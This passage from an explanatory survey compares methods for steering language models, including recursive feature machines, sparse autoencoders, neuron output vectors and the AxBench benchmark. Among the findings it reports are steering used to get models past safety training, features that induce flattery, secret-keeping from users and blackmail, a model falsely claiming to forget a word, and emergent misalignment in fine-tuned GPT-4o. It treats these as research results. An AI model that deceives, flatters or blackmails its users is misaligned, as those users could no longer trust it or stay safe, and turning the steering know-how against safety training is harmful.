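| Personas | 62.5% | 48.9% | 62.7% | 60.2% |
| Experts | 54.7% | 43.1% | 78.6% | 61.0% |
| Moods | 99.0% | 97.1% | 99.0% | 97.8% |
| Average | 49.3% | 42.1% | 78.2% | 74.4% |

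Changing the token raised the RFM's average by 29 points, while switching from a difference of means to an RFM added only 7 points with the original token and 4 with the better one. The score of 10.3 per cent therefore reflected a poor choice of token rather than a lack of usable directions for most fears.

Both methods induced moods easily, helped by questions such as "How are you feeling today?" and sample prompts that asked for answers of 20 words or less. When asked where it would like to go, a model steered with an "overjoyed" vector from a well-chosen token wrote in capitals that it would fly to Bora Bora. A score of 99 per cent on such questions doesn't show whether the mood would last through a long conversation or affect how the model writes code.

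### Giving the predictor better labels

Davarmanesh and colleagues argue that prompts with the added sentence are not all equally good examples, although the standard labels treat them that way. An instruction to act like somebody who is afraid of snakes should have a large effect on "What is your greatest fear?" but perhaps none on "What color is the sky?" They therefore replaced the label of 1 with the amount of attention from the chosen token to the instruction. These soft labels differ at each layer.

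With soft labels, the RFM's average score rose from 78.2 to 94.8 per cent. The researchers had tried a wider range of strengths with soft labels, which could have raised the score because they count the best result. But when they used the same wide range for both kinds of label, the average was still about 95 per cent with soft labels and 78 per cent with ordinary ones.

This is an advantage over a difference of means, which in its standard form has no obvious way to use soft labels. Linear regression, a much simpler predictor than an RFM, also improved with soft labels, from 50.8 to 83.5 per cent. But soft labels didn't always help. The RFM's score for moods fell slightly, from 99.0 to 96.9 per cent.

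Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) used another kind of graded label in *Aggregate and conquer*, an early version of the Science study. They trained an RFM on Amazon appliance reviews, with the customers' ratings from 1 to 5 as labels. They then had Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B review 100 average items while adding different amounts of the resulting vector. The ratings moved gradually between very negative and very positive. Happiness and anger also come in degrees, so the same approach could suit them, but a vector from examples labelled only as happy or unhappy might also give intermediate results at intermediate strengths.

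### Are newer and larger models easier to steer?

The Science paper tested only open models, including Llama and DeepSeek, because steering requires access to a model's activations, which closed models such as Claude don't provide. It reported that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable", as UC San Diego quotes it. If the trend holds, these methods should become more useful as models improve, including for attacks, since the study showed that steering can get models past their safety training.

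The follow-up results make the trend less clear. With ordinary labels and the token chosen by attention, the RFM averaged 78.2 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B, 83.0 per cent on Llama 3.1 70B, and 74.7 per cent on Llama 3.3 70B. With soft labels and the same amount of data, the 8B model reached 94.8 per cent, while the two 70B models reached 72.5 and 83.0 per cent. Tripling the data raised the 70B models to 84.3 and 85.9 per cent.

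The researchers used different steering strengths for different models, so these figures don't cleanly isolate the effect of model size. They do show that how steerable a model appears depends heavily on the method used to extract the vector. The advantage of larger models in the original study could come partly from a choice of token that worked poorly for the smaller ones.

### Transfer between languages

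If a model uses the same direction for anger in every language, a vector from English prompts should also work in Chinese. The Science study reports that its method works in languages including Chinese and Hindi. ScienceBlog gives one example, a "conspiracy theorist" concept that was learned only from English data and also worked in Chinese.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports a more controlled experiment, although it concerns a task, not a personality trait. The researchers gave a model a prompt that mixed examples of Spanish antonyms with Spanish words translated into English. They then added a vector for "antonym" taken from English prompts. The model produced the Spanish antonym, not an English antonym or translation, so the vector seems to represent the idea of an antonym separately from the language.

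Other vectors do partly reflect the language of their examples. *From Stories to Features* (2026) averages activation differences over matched pairs of stories in five languages. In Qwen3 8B, the differences from the Mandarin stories formed their own cluster, and part of what set them apart was the same across concepts. A vector from Mandarin stories alone would include that shared part, which presumably reflects Mandarin rather than the concept. Averaging over several languages reduces its share of the vector.

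The same paper looks at which tokens each vector makes more likely. In the Qwen model, 376 vectors promoted a token in a script that didn't appear in any of the stories, and in 144 cases some of these tokens were specific to the vector's concept. This suggests that the vectors' connection to concepts extends beyond the languages used to find them. But vectors found from the same stories favoured different scripts in different models, so a developer would need to check each model separately.

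Beaglehole and colleagues also found vectors that made models answer in Mandarin, German or Spanish. Vectors found with an RFM, linear regression, logistic regression, principal components or a difference of means all worked about equally well.

It is surprising that a direction found by training a predictor can also steer the model. A predictor can distinguish English from Chinese by the characters alone, so there is no obvious reason why the direction it uses should also turn an English answer into a Chinese one. In the last section, the best direction for predicting utility had little or no effect on the text. Beaglehole and colleagues regard the link between detection and steering as a fundamental open question.

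### Steering several concepts at once

To combine two traits, Beaglehole and colleagues add a weighted sum of their vectors at each layer:

h′ = h + ε(av₁ + bv₂)

The weights a and b set the balance between the traits, and ε sets the overall strength. This method made Llama 3.1 8B give dishonest answers in Shakespearean English or in verse. Earlier researchers had reported that adding combinations of vectors at the same layer failed. The successes here are individual examples, which show that combinations can work but not how often.

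Overlap between vectors makes the strengths harder to set. The happiness direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the politeness direction (0, 1, 0) from the first section have a dot product of 0.8. If we add one unit of each, the projection onto each direction rises by 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, nearly double the intended push. If the directions were at right angles, each projection would rise by exactly 1. Dishonesty and Shakespearean style may be relatively easy to adjust separately, since one mostly affects what the model says and the other how it says it. Two similar emotions would probably be harder.

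### When the more complex method is worth using

Both methods work only if the model can act out the trait when asked. Persona vectors also need a judge that can recognise the trait, and two sets of answers that don't differ too much in other ways. RFM needs no judge until testing, but half of its prompts tell the model to play a role and the other half have no instruction, so the resulting vector could include a general role-playing component. Persona vectors use opposing instructions, which should cancel more of this component.

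An RFM takes less than a minute to compute, so computing time is not a strong reason to avoid it. Persona vectors may well take longer, because the model has to write many answers and a judge has to score them. An RFM is harder to use mainly because it has extra settings to choose, such as L, λ and the number of rounds, and because it is harder to work out what went wrong when a vector fails.

For moods, the RFM has almost no advantage over a difference of means, which scored within two points of it at the original token. It also has almost no advantage over linear regression in detecting truthfulness. Beaglehole and colleagues compared the two on TruthGen, a benchmark of truthful and untruthful answers, using the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1. Using the best single layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the RFM scored 0.881 and linear regression 0.887. On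 Llama 3.3 70B, the scores were 0.909 and 0.907.

The RFM did better on narrower or more complicated concepts. It led the difference of means by 18 points for experts, even with a well-chosen token. In the earlier tests, it was the best method overall for making a model rewrite Python programs in JavaScript, while principal components produced no valid translations. In another test, the researchers tried to make Llama treat "Newton" as the American football player Cam Newton instead of the physicist. With the RFM vector, the model accurately summarized the player's career. With the vector from linear regression, it credited Newton with both the laws of motion and the invention of the first baseball.

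A developer who only wants a more cheerful assistant may not need either method. Both begin with an instruction that already produces the trait, so leaving that instruction in the prompt is simpler. In *AXBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of methods for controlling language models, prompting beat every steering method tested, although a difference of means was among the best at detecting concepts. Vectors are more useful for tasks that a prompt can't do, such as measuring how a set of training data would shift a model's character.

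## Finding sparse features and neurons that carry a trait

Contrast pairs and recursive feature machines both require researchers to choose a trait before they start searching. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers can first train a dictionary of directions, called features, and then search it for ones that correspond to flattery, sadness or other traits. Anthropic built dictionaries of up to 34 million features for one of its commercial models in 2024, and a year later OpenAI used the same technique to find features that make a helpful model malicious. In 2026 several groups argued that researchers can do much of this with a model's own neurons, without training a dictionary.

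### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation h and computes how active each dictionary entry, or feature, is. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its activity and adds up the results, which should come close to h. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use these formulas:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

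ĥ = b₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here fᵢ is the activity of feature i, dᵢ is its direction, and ĥ is the rebuilt activation. Training sets dᵢ, wᵢ, bᵢ and b₀. The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero, so a feature's activity is always zero or positive.

A made-up dictionary with three features, for activations of only two numbers, is small enough to work through by hand. The directions are

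d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.6, 0.8)

and, with b₀ at zero, the encoder computes

f₁ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂)

f₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 2h₁)

f₃ = ReLU(2.5h₁ + 2.5h₂ − 12.5)

For the activation (3, 4), the values inside the brackets are −1, −2 and 5. Only feature 3 is active, and the decoder recovers the activation exactly: 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The activation (5, 0) makes only feature 1 active, and (0, 5) only feature 2. So the dictionary can tell three features apart in a space with two axes, as long as they occur one at a time. When features 1 and 2 occur together, as in (5, 5), the encoder activates only feature 3, at 12.5, and the decoder returns (7.5, 10) instead of (5, 5). Real dictionaries also rely on few features being active at once.

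Training minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + … + fₙ‖dₙ‖)

The first part is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty. In the example, features 1 and 2 with activities of 3 and 4 would also rebuild (3, 4) perfectly, but their penalty would be 7λ, compared with 5λ for feature 3 alone, so training favors the explanation with one active feature. The penalty multiplies each activity by the length of its direction so that the network can't reduce the penalty just by shrinking the activities and lengthening the directions.

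The penalty also makes an SAE's feature activities too low. With λ = 1, lowering feature 3 from 5 to 4.5 adds 0.25 to the reconstruction loss but reduces the penalty by 0.5. *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) describes two other ways to get sparsity. A top-k SAE keeps the k highest activities for each token and sets the rest to zero, so it doesn't need the penalty. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold, leaves activities above it unchanged, and sets those below it to zero.

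### Labelling a feature and clamping it

Features are unlabeled after training. To label one, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and look for what they have in common, or have a language model do so. Templeton and colleagues checked four of their labels by asking Claude 3 Opus to grade about 1,000 examples for each feature. When a feature was strongly active, the text almost always matched its label, but weak activity was less specific. For instance, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was slightly active on other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers picked these four features because their meanings were straightforward, so we can't judge from the grades how good a typical label is.

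It is harder to check whether a feature responds to every text about its subject. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation in every language. They had no reliable way to check this for abstract subjects, which would include most character traits.

Researchers can find candidate features for a trait by running several prompts that involve it, keeping the features that are active on all of them, and discarding any that are also active on prompts without it. They use a similar contrast to find steering vectors, but this method produces a short list of separate features instead of one blended vector.

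To steer with a feature, Templeton and colleagues clamp it, which means holding its activity at a chosen value c:

h′ = h + (c − f)d

Suppose we clamp feature 3 of the toy dictionary to 10. On the activation (3, 4), where the feature's activity is already 5, clamping adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) and gives (6, 8). On (5, 0), where the feature is inactive, it adds 10 × (0.6, 0.8) and gives (11, 8). Ordinary steering would add the same vector in both cases.

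The formula changes the original activation rather than the SAE's reconstruction, so it keeps whatever the SAE failed to capture, which can be a lot. In a comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Bushnaq estimated that replacing the activations at a single layer with their reconstructions made a model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation.

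### Claude 3 Sonnet

Before 2024, researchers had mostly tested SAEs on small models, and nobody knew whether they would work on a large one. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and the SAEs' reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the original activations.

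| Features in the dictionary | Share never active in a sample of 10 million tokens | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 |
| 4 million | 35% | 2 |
| 34 million | 65% | 11 |

The right-hand column is an example of feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides a broad feature into several narrower ones. This could make it harder to control anger with a single feature, because a large dictionary may have separate features for road rage, moral outrage and irritation.

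In the best-known demonstration, clamping the bridge feature to ten times its highest observed activity in ordinary text made the model identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of this model, and it brought up the bridge in almost every answer.

Other features affected how the model treated its user. Turning up a feature for sycophantic praise made the model flatter the user extravagantly. Turning up one for secrecy made it write a plan in its scratchpad to keep something from the user, though the user had given it no reason to.

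In one honesty experiment, a user asked the model to forget a word. By default, the model falsely replied that it had done so, though the word was still in the conversation. Clamping a feature for inner conflict to a high value made the model admit that it could not forget the word. Turning up a feature for openness and honesty also produced a more truthful reply. These results are more convincing than the Mistral example because the content of the answer became more accurate, whereas the honesty vector made Mistral promise to be honest and then leave out the party.

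The inner conflict feature's effect on honesty is surprising, because its nearest neighbours in the dictionary concern trade-offs, opposing principles, reluctance and guilt. Perhaps the model's false reply was a polite convention, and strengthening the feature made the model treat the request as a problem to discuss. The experiment covers only one kind of request, so we can't tell whether the feature would reduce other lies.

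The researchers also used the dictionary to examine one case of the model inferring an emotion. They gave the model the prompt "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and switched off each active feature in turn to see which ones made "sad" more likely than "happy". The two with the largest effect were a feature for wanting to be alone and a feature for sadness. The model had therefore begun to infer John's mood by the middle layer, although the prompt doesn't mention sadness.

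Templeton and colleagues warned readers not to infer too much from features for lying or power-seeking. A model needs to represent lies to understand a novel, even if it never lies. The researchers described the features as plausibly useful for safety but did not show that any of them were.

### OpenAI's persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used an SAE to investigate emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong advice in eight areas, such as health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 user requests in each dataset. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad advice about cars suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

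The researchers measured misalignment with 44 test prompts and a GPT-4o judge. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent towards humans or promoted something illegal or unethical.

Their SAE had 2.1 million features and was trained on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o. The researchers ran the test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features, adding a multiple of the feature's direction at every token. Then they adjusted the steering strength for the most promising features so that no more than 10 per cent of answers were incoherent, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment. Subtracting these features' directions from the fine-tuned models' activations made the models less misaligned.

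The most powerful feature, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature, ranked only tenth by increase in activity, so a larger increase does not necessarily mean a feature matters more. In ordinary text it is most active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters, and it was also strongly active on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a character. Steering with it produced answers in the style of a comic villain. Several of the other nine features involve sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

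Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters during its initial training. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give dangerous advice about brakes, so training on such advice strengthens the villain character, which also makes the model more likely to suggest crimes such as robbing banks. The written reasoning of o3-mini, another OpenAI model, provides some independent support for this. When the researchers rewarded it for wrong answers, it sometimes referred to itself as having a "bad boy" persona.

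The steering results suggest that broad misbehaviour has several components. Turning up the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate, whereas turning up a feature for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors. Models fine-tuned on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers than models fine-tuned on subtly wrong advice, and a feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in the models given obviously wrong advice.

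The toxic persona feature could also work as an early warning of misalignment. Its activity separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. When the researchers mixed good and bad training data, the feature's activity rose substantially with as little as 5 per cent bad data, while the models still scored zero for misalignment. Misaligned answers did not appear until the share of bad data reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems, which scored zero on the 44 prompts but was more deceptive in other tests.

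Further fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples nearly eliminated the misbehaviour, even when the examples were health advice and the original problem was insecure code. This is simpler than steering, which requires subtracting a vector every time the model runs. The SAE mainly helped the researchers understand what had gone wrong.

Emergent misalignment may also involve more than a strengthened toxic persona. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that training on insecure code also damages a model's ability to keep different characters distinct. When the researchers asked models to play a variety of personas, the activations of the model trained on insecure code varied along fewer directions than those of the original model or one trained on secure code. Subtracting the toxic persona might not restore that variety.

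### The return to neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs partly because single neurons seemed to respond to too many unrelated things to be useful. Templeton and colleagues found randomly chosen SAE features much easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons. They also found that for 82 per cent of the features they sampled from their smallest SAE, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

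Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used the firing strengths of individual neurons to study which components carry out a task. They argue that earlier comparisons were wrong to use the output of the whole feed-forward network, which mixes the neurons' contributions together.

They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, where the model should continue "The parents" with "are", not "is". Using 300 pairs of sentences, they estimated how much each neuron contributed to the choice and kept the top contributors. On 40 new pairs, they replaced all the other neurons' firing strengths with averages and measured what fraction of the model's preference for the right verb remained. For example, if the full model favoured "are" by 4 points and the reduced model favoured it by 3.8, the score would be 0.95. They also replaced only the chosen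 neurons' firing strengths, which should make the preference disappear.

About 200 of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests. Using firing strengths instead of mixed outputs made the necessary set about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap with SAE features. Grammar is much simpler than honesty, though, and an anger circuit could be far larger. In the paper's other case, which is a little closer to steering, the model had to name the capital of the state a city is in. Small groups of neurons carried the intermediate steps, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

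Other results suggest that individual neurons are easier to understand than researchers had thought. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for the interpretability company Goodfire. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activity on each run increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons. In a test that mixed relevant passages with random text, a judge used these descriptions to predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire. Most neurons had a single main function, though some were polysemantic.

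In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. According to the summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (2026), Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B found that about 90 per cent of neurons had one main function and only 2 to 4 per cent looked like arbitrary mixtures. The summary also reports that SAEs mostly rediscovered existing neurons.

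That last claim is hard to reconcile with the low correlations in Claude 3 Sonnet. The discrepancy may arise partly because the residual stream adds up the outputs of many neurons from many layers, so a feature found there could combine several neurons that each make sense alone. The studies also used different models and tests. Templeton and colleagues judged neurons by the texts that activated them, while the newer work gives more weight to the strongest activations and to each neuron's effect on the output.

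*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that fires on a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

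### Steering with a neuron's output vector

If a neuron always adds the same vector, that vector is a ready-made candidate for steering. Researchers can add it at every token, whether or not the neuron would have fired there:

h′ = h + αw

Here w is the neuron's output vector, scaled to length 1. The sign of the neuron's activation needs checking first, because neurons in many current models can also have negative activations. The "John" neuron does, so it promotes the name by subtracting its vector.

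In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons' output vectors to steer open models and detect harmful text. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that made them fire most, automatic descriptions of those passages, and a readout of what each output vector contributes to the model's answer. No step required labelled examples or training. The chosen vectors steered the models about as well as trained methods did. They generally beat keyword search at recognising harmful text but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

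This is a surprisingly good result for vectors that take almost no work to obtain, but it applies to neurons that somebody had carefully selected. The *Neuron Persona Library* instead tested all 442,368 neurons in Qwen3 8B, pushing each one up and then down and asking the model "Who are you?" In about 4 per cent of the replies (34,220 of 884,736), the model said it was something other than an AI. For example, pushing one neuron in layer 7 made it claim to be a smallpox virus.

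These pushes were large, between 0.5 and 1.25 times the typical length of the activation. A random vector of that size might also produce some strange replies, so we can't assume that layer 7 has a neuron for smallpox. A language model assigned the labels, no human checked them, and all the replies answer the same question.

### What a dictionary offers and what it costs

Anthropic could compute an "evil" vector for its persona experiments because it already knew to look for evil. With a dictionary of features, researchers can compare a model before and after training and see which features changed, without choosing a trait in advance. Wang and colleagues made this comparison using only the fine-tuning data, without their 44 misalignment prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity rose most. Someone reading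 the labels of those 100 features could have suspected a problem before seeing any malicious answers.

The case was favourable because the fine-tuning was short and narrow, so the misbehaviour was likely to be among the largest changes, and because the researchers already knew it was there. Confirming that a feature causes a behaviour still requires a test for that behaviour. But the researchers report faster progress with the SAE than with simpler methods of representation engineering.

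Training an SAE requires activations from a great deal of text, and a dictionary for one layer of one model doesn't carry over to another model. Even a very large dictionary has gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them in a dictionary of 34 million features. They estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion live features to include a dedicated one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Anger and flattery are common enough in text that a large dictionary should have features for them, but it could miss a rare trait that a researcher might find in a minute with a contrast pair.

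When a dictionary has split a trait into pieces, researchers have to put them back together. Wong and colleagues do this for languages. They run 100 sentences in German, say, through an SAE and keep the features that are active on all of them. They then drop the ones that are also active on random strings of tokens, which leaves fewer than five. The steering vector is a weighted sum of the strongest of these:

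v = f̄₁d₁ + … + f̄ₖdₖ

Each weight f̄ is the feature's average activity on the German text. Across two Gemma models, Llama 3.1 8B and twelve languages, steering this way gave better translations into the intended language, on average, than the other steering methods tested. The same filter would work less well for anger, because comparing against random tokens would not remove features for English or for dialogue. Researchers would need calm text as the comparison, which means using a contrast pair again.

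An SAE's output also takes work to read, because it lists the active features separately for every token. Even a short conversation can produce thousands, many of them about punctuation or particular words. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers averaged the activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the SAE. They tried this on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. For a turn in which an assistant answered a number puzzle wrongly, the ordinary SAE's top features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the one trained on averages had a top feature for incorrect answers to such puzzles. A judge preferred the averaged features as a full description of a turn 77 per cent of the time. They scored lower at picking out a turn from ten (74 per cent compared with 95) because they lose the specific words. Averaging still seems better for finding a trait, which usually lasts longer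 than one word.

Searching neurons doesn't require training a dictionary, and it may offer the same chance of finding traits nobody has named. Shone and Dunlap studied models that fine-tuning had given hidden triggers or emergent misalignment, and compared each neuron with its counterpart in the original model. The comparison helped an auditor find behaviours that the training had hidden.

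## Selecting the sparse features that change the output

A dictionary may contain many features that are active on angry text, and some of them won't make a model write angrily. A customer-service assistant has to recognise an angry complaint to write a soothing reply, so a feature that detects anger could matter most when the output should be calm. A feature can detect anger without making the model write angrily because the SAE's encoder determines when the feature is active, while steering adds its decoder direction. A label based on the text that activates a feature is therefore a poor guide to how its direction will affect later layers.

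### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which respond to patterns in the text, from output features, which push the model towards particular words. They tell the two apart using the logit lens, which treats a feature's direction as if it were the model's final activation and reads off the 20 tokens it would make most likely.

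One input feature, from layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model, failed to make the model write about primary things, even though it is active on the word "primary" and the logit lens also gives "primary". At medium strength it had no visible effect on a continuation of "She saw a", and at high strength the model repeated the word "school". The later layers seem to have treated the added vector as information about the current word, and then predicted what usually follows "primary".

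By contrast, the logit lens gives "hair" for a layer 22 feature that is not active on that word. With this feature strengthened, the model wrote about "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess".

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Features in the first half of each model's layers mostly detected input words, those in the last third mostly promoted output words, and very few did both. Features in the layers between usually did neither by these measures, which is inconvenient because researchers often look for abstract traits in the middle layers.

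### Scoring a feature by the words it promotes

To find output features, Arad and colleagues strengthen each feature while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience,". They take the highest-ranked of the feature's 20 logit-lens tokens and compute

P = (1 − r/V) × p

Here p is the token's probability and r is its rank among the V tokens in the model's vocabulary. The output score is P with steering minus P without it. Suppose V is 100,000 and steering moves "hair" from rank 5,000 and probability 0.00001 to rank 1 and probability 0.8. P rises from almost zero to about 0.8, so the output score is about 0.8. The actual scores were 0.81 for the "hair" feature and 0.000005 for the "primary" feature.

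The score takes about six seconds per feature to compute and needs no examples of the concept. With only the features that scored above 0.9, steered texts of 20 tokens contained 1.1 to 1.4 of the listed tokens on average, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 with all features. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. The test is a little circular because it counts the same tokens that the score uses, but it shows that the effect carries over to other prompts.

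*Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used a similar search for emotions. It ranked the features of a Llama 8B model by how strongly their directions promote words for an emotion, had a language model check the top 15, and steered with the best two. The chosen anger feature promotes "wrath", "glare" and "demanding". When the model wrote scenes with this feature strengthened, a panel of five LLM judges classified the result as anger in all five runs. The search found a working feature for each of twelve emotions, though each feature was tested in only a few runs.

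Scores that use only activations are much less reliable. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) selected features by the size of a coefficient linking their activity to the model's output. In four sets of tests, the median coefficient was about 130 to 400 times as large as the effect of steering, and 21 to 50 per cent of the coefficients had the wrong sign. A researcher who relied on the sign to make a model angrier could easily strengthen a feature that makes it less angry.

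*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selected features by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token. The selected features steered well, but among the best of them, the ones that were easier to interpret were no better at steering.

Combining features may help when a dictionary has split a trait across several of them. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) found that some random selections from the top 150 features steered better than the 100 with the highest activation-based scores. Its method starts with high-ranked features and adds others with similar directions. On Llama 2 7B, this raised the success rate of one selection method from 59.7 to 62.7 per cent for sentiment and from 80.8 to 85.3 per cent for making text less toxic. The gains on Gemma 2 2B were mostly smaller.

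### Following a feature's downstream connections

A middle-layer feature may influence the output mainly by activating other features, and the logit lens can't detect this indirect effect. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) therefore looked at which later features it promotes or suppresses. They used a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but has features that also connect across layers. They measured each connection using the model's weights and how often the two features are active together.

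Their main example involves two features that are active on the word "green" and promote "green" in the logit lens. Both are active when the model reads a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing the first changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature's connections led to features for hexadecimal colour codes, which web pages use to specify colours. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green instead, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue. So a feature that has no effect on the output for one prompt may still change it for another.

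The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group changed the model's answer. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means Claude always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information given about each feature | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it | 0.457 |
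| Activating text and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Activating text and downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Opus did barely better than chance when given only the activating text, which is the usual basis for a label. The connections helped, but even the best score was far from 0, and the test had only ten groups. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) also found that the best descriptions combined information about a feature's inputs and its effects.

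When selecting features for a trait, it may help to distinguish those related to discussing the trait from those related to acting on it. Goel and colleagues compared several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one had connections that suggested acting out of desperation, and only that one made the model resort to blackmail in a test scenario.

### AxBench

*AXBENCH* compares methods for detecting and producing concepts, with 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts are automatically generated labels for SAE features, taken from the public catalogue Neuronpedia. For methods that need training, the benchmark provides 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

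In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while the researchers try to make it include the concept. An LLM judge gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the score 0. A fluent essay about the Golden Gate Bridge therefore scores 0 if the user asked for a soup recipe. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions per concept and tested the best strength on another five.

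The table gives the main averages. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trains a small edit to the activations) | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA (trains small matrices added to the weights) | – | 0.615 |
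| ReFT-r1 (trains one direction to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering, much like the logistic regression direction for utility in Zou and colleagues' tests. Choosing the SAE feature that best detected each concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

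The benchmark is good evidence that picking a feature by its automatic label works badly. It is weaker evidence about what an SAE can do, because a wrong label lowers the SAE's score even if the feature steers well towards something else. The paper attributes part of the SAEs' poor performance to the labels, which tend to describe single words rather than abstract ideas.

### Replies to AxBench

Arad and colleagues reran the SAE test on Gemma 2 9B and dropped features with low output scores.

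| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE score published in *AXBENCH* | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Rerun with all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Rerun with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but at layer 31 about three quarters of the increase appeared before any filtering. Their rerun also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and possibly different instructions. Filtering removes the concepts whose features score badly, whereas the other methods were tested on the full list. The filter helps to avoid bad features, but it doesn't find a good feature for a concept already chosen.

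Jørgensen and Hansen gave a more thorough reply in *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026). They replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had put on posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. For example, a feature is labelled "baseball" if it is active on a large share of the tokens in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely in other posts. The researchers ignored tags with too few posts, dropped features with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches for each of 11 forums.

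With these features, steering on Gemma 2 9B scored far above the original SAE result. It came close to the published LoRA score and matched it on several forums. Steering was almost as good as prompting at getting the concept into the answer, but its overall score was lower. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and doubt that it is useful in production.

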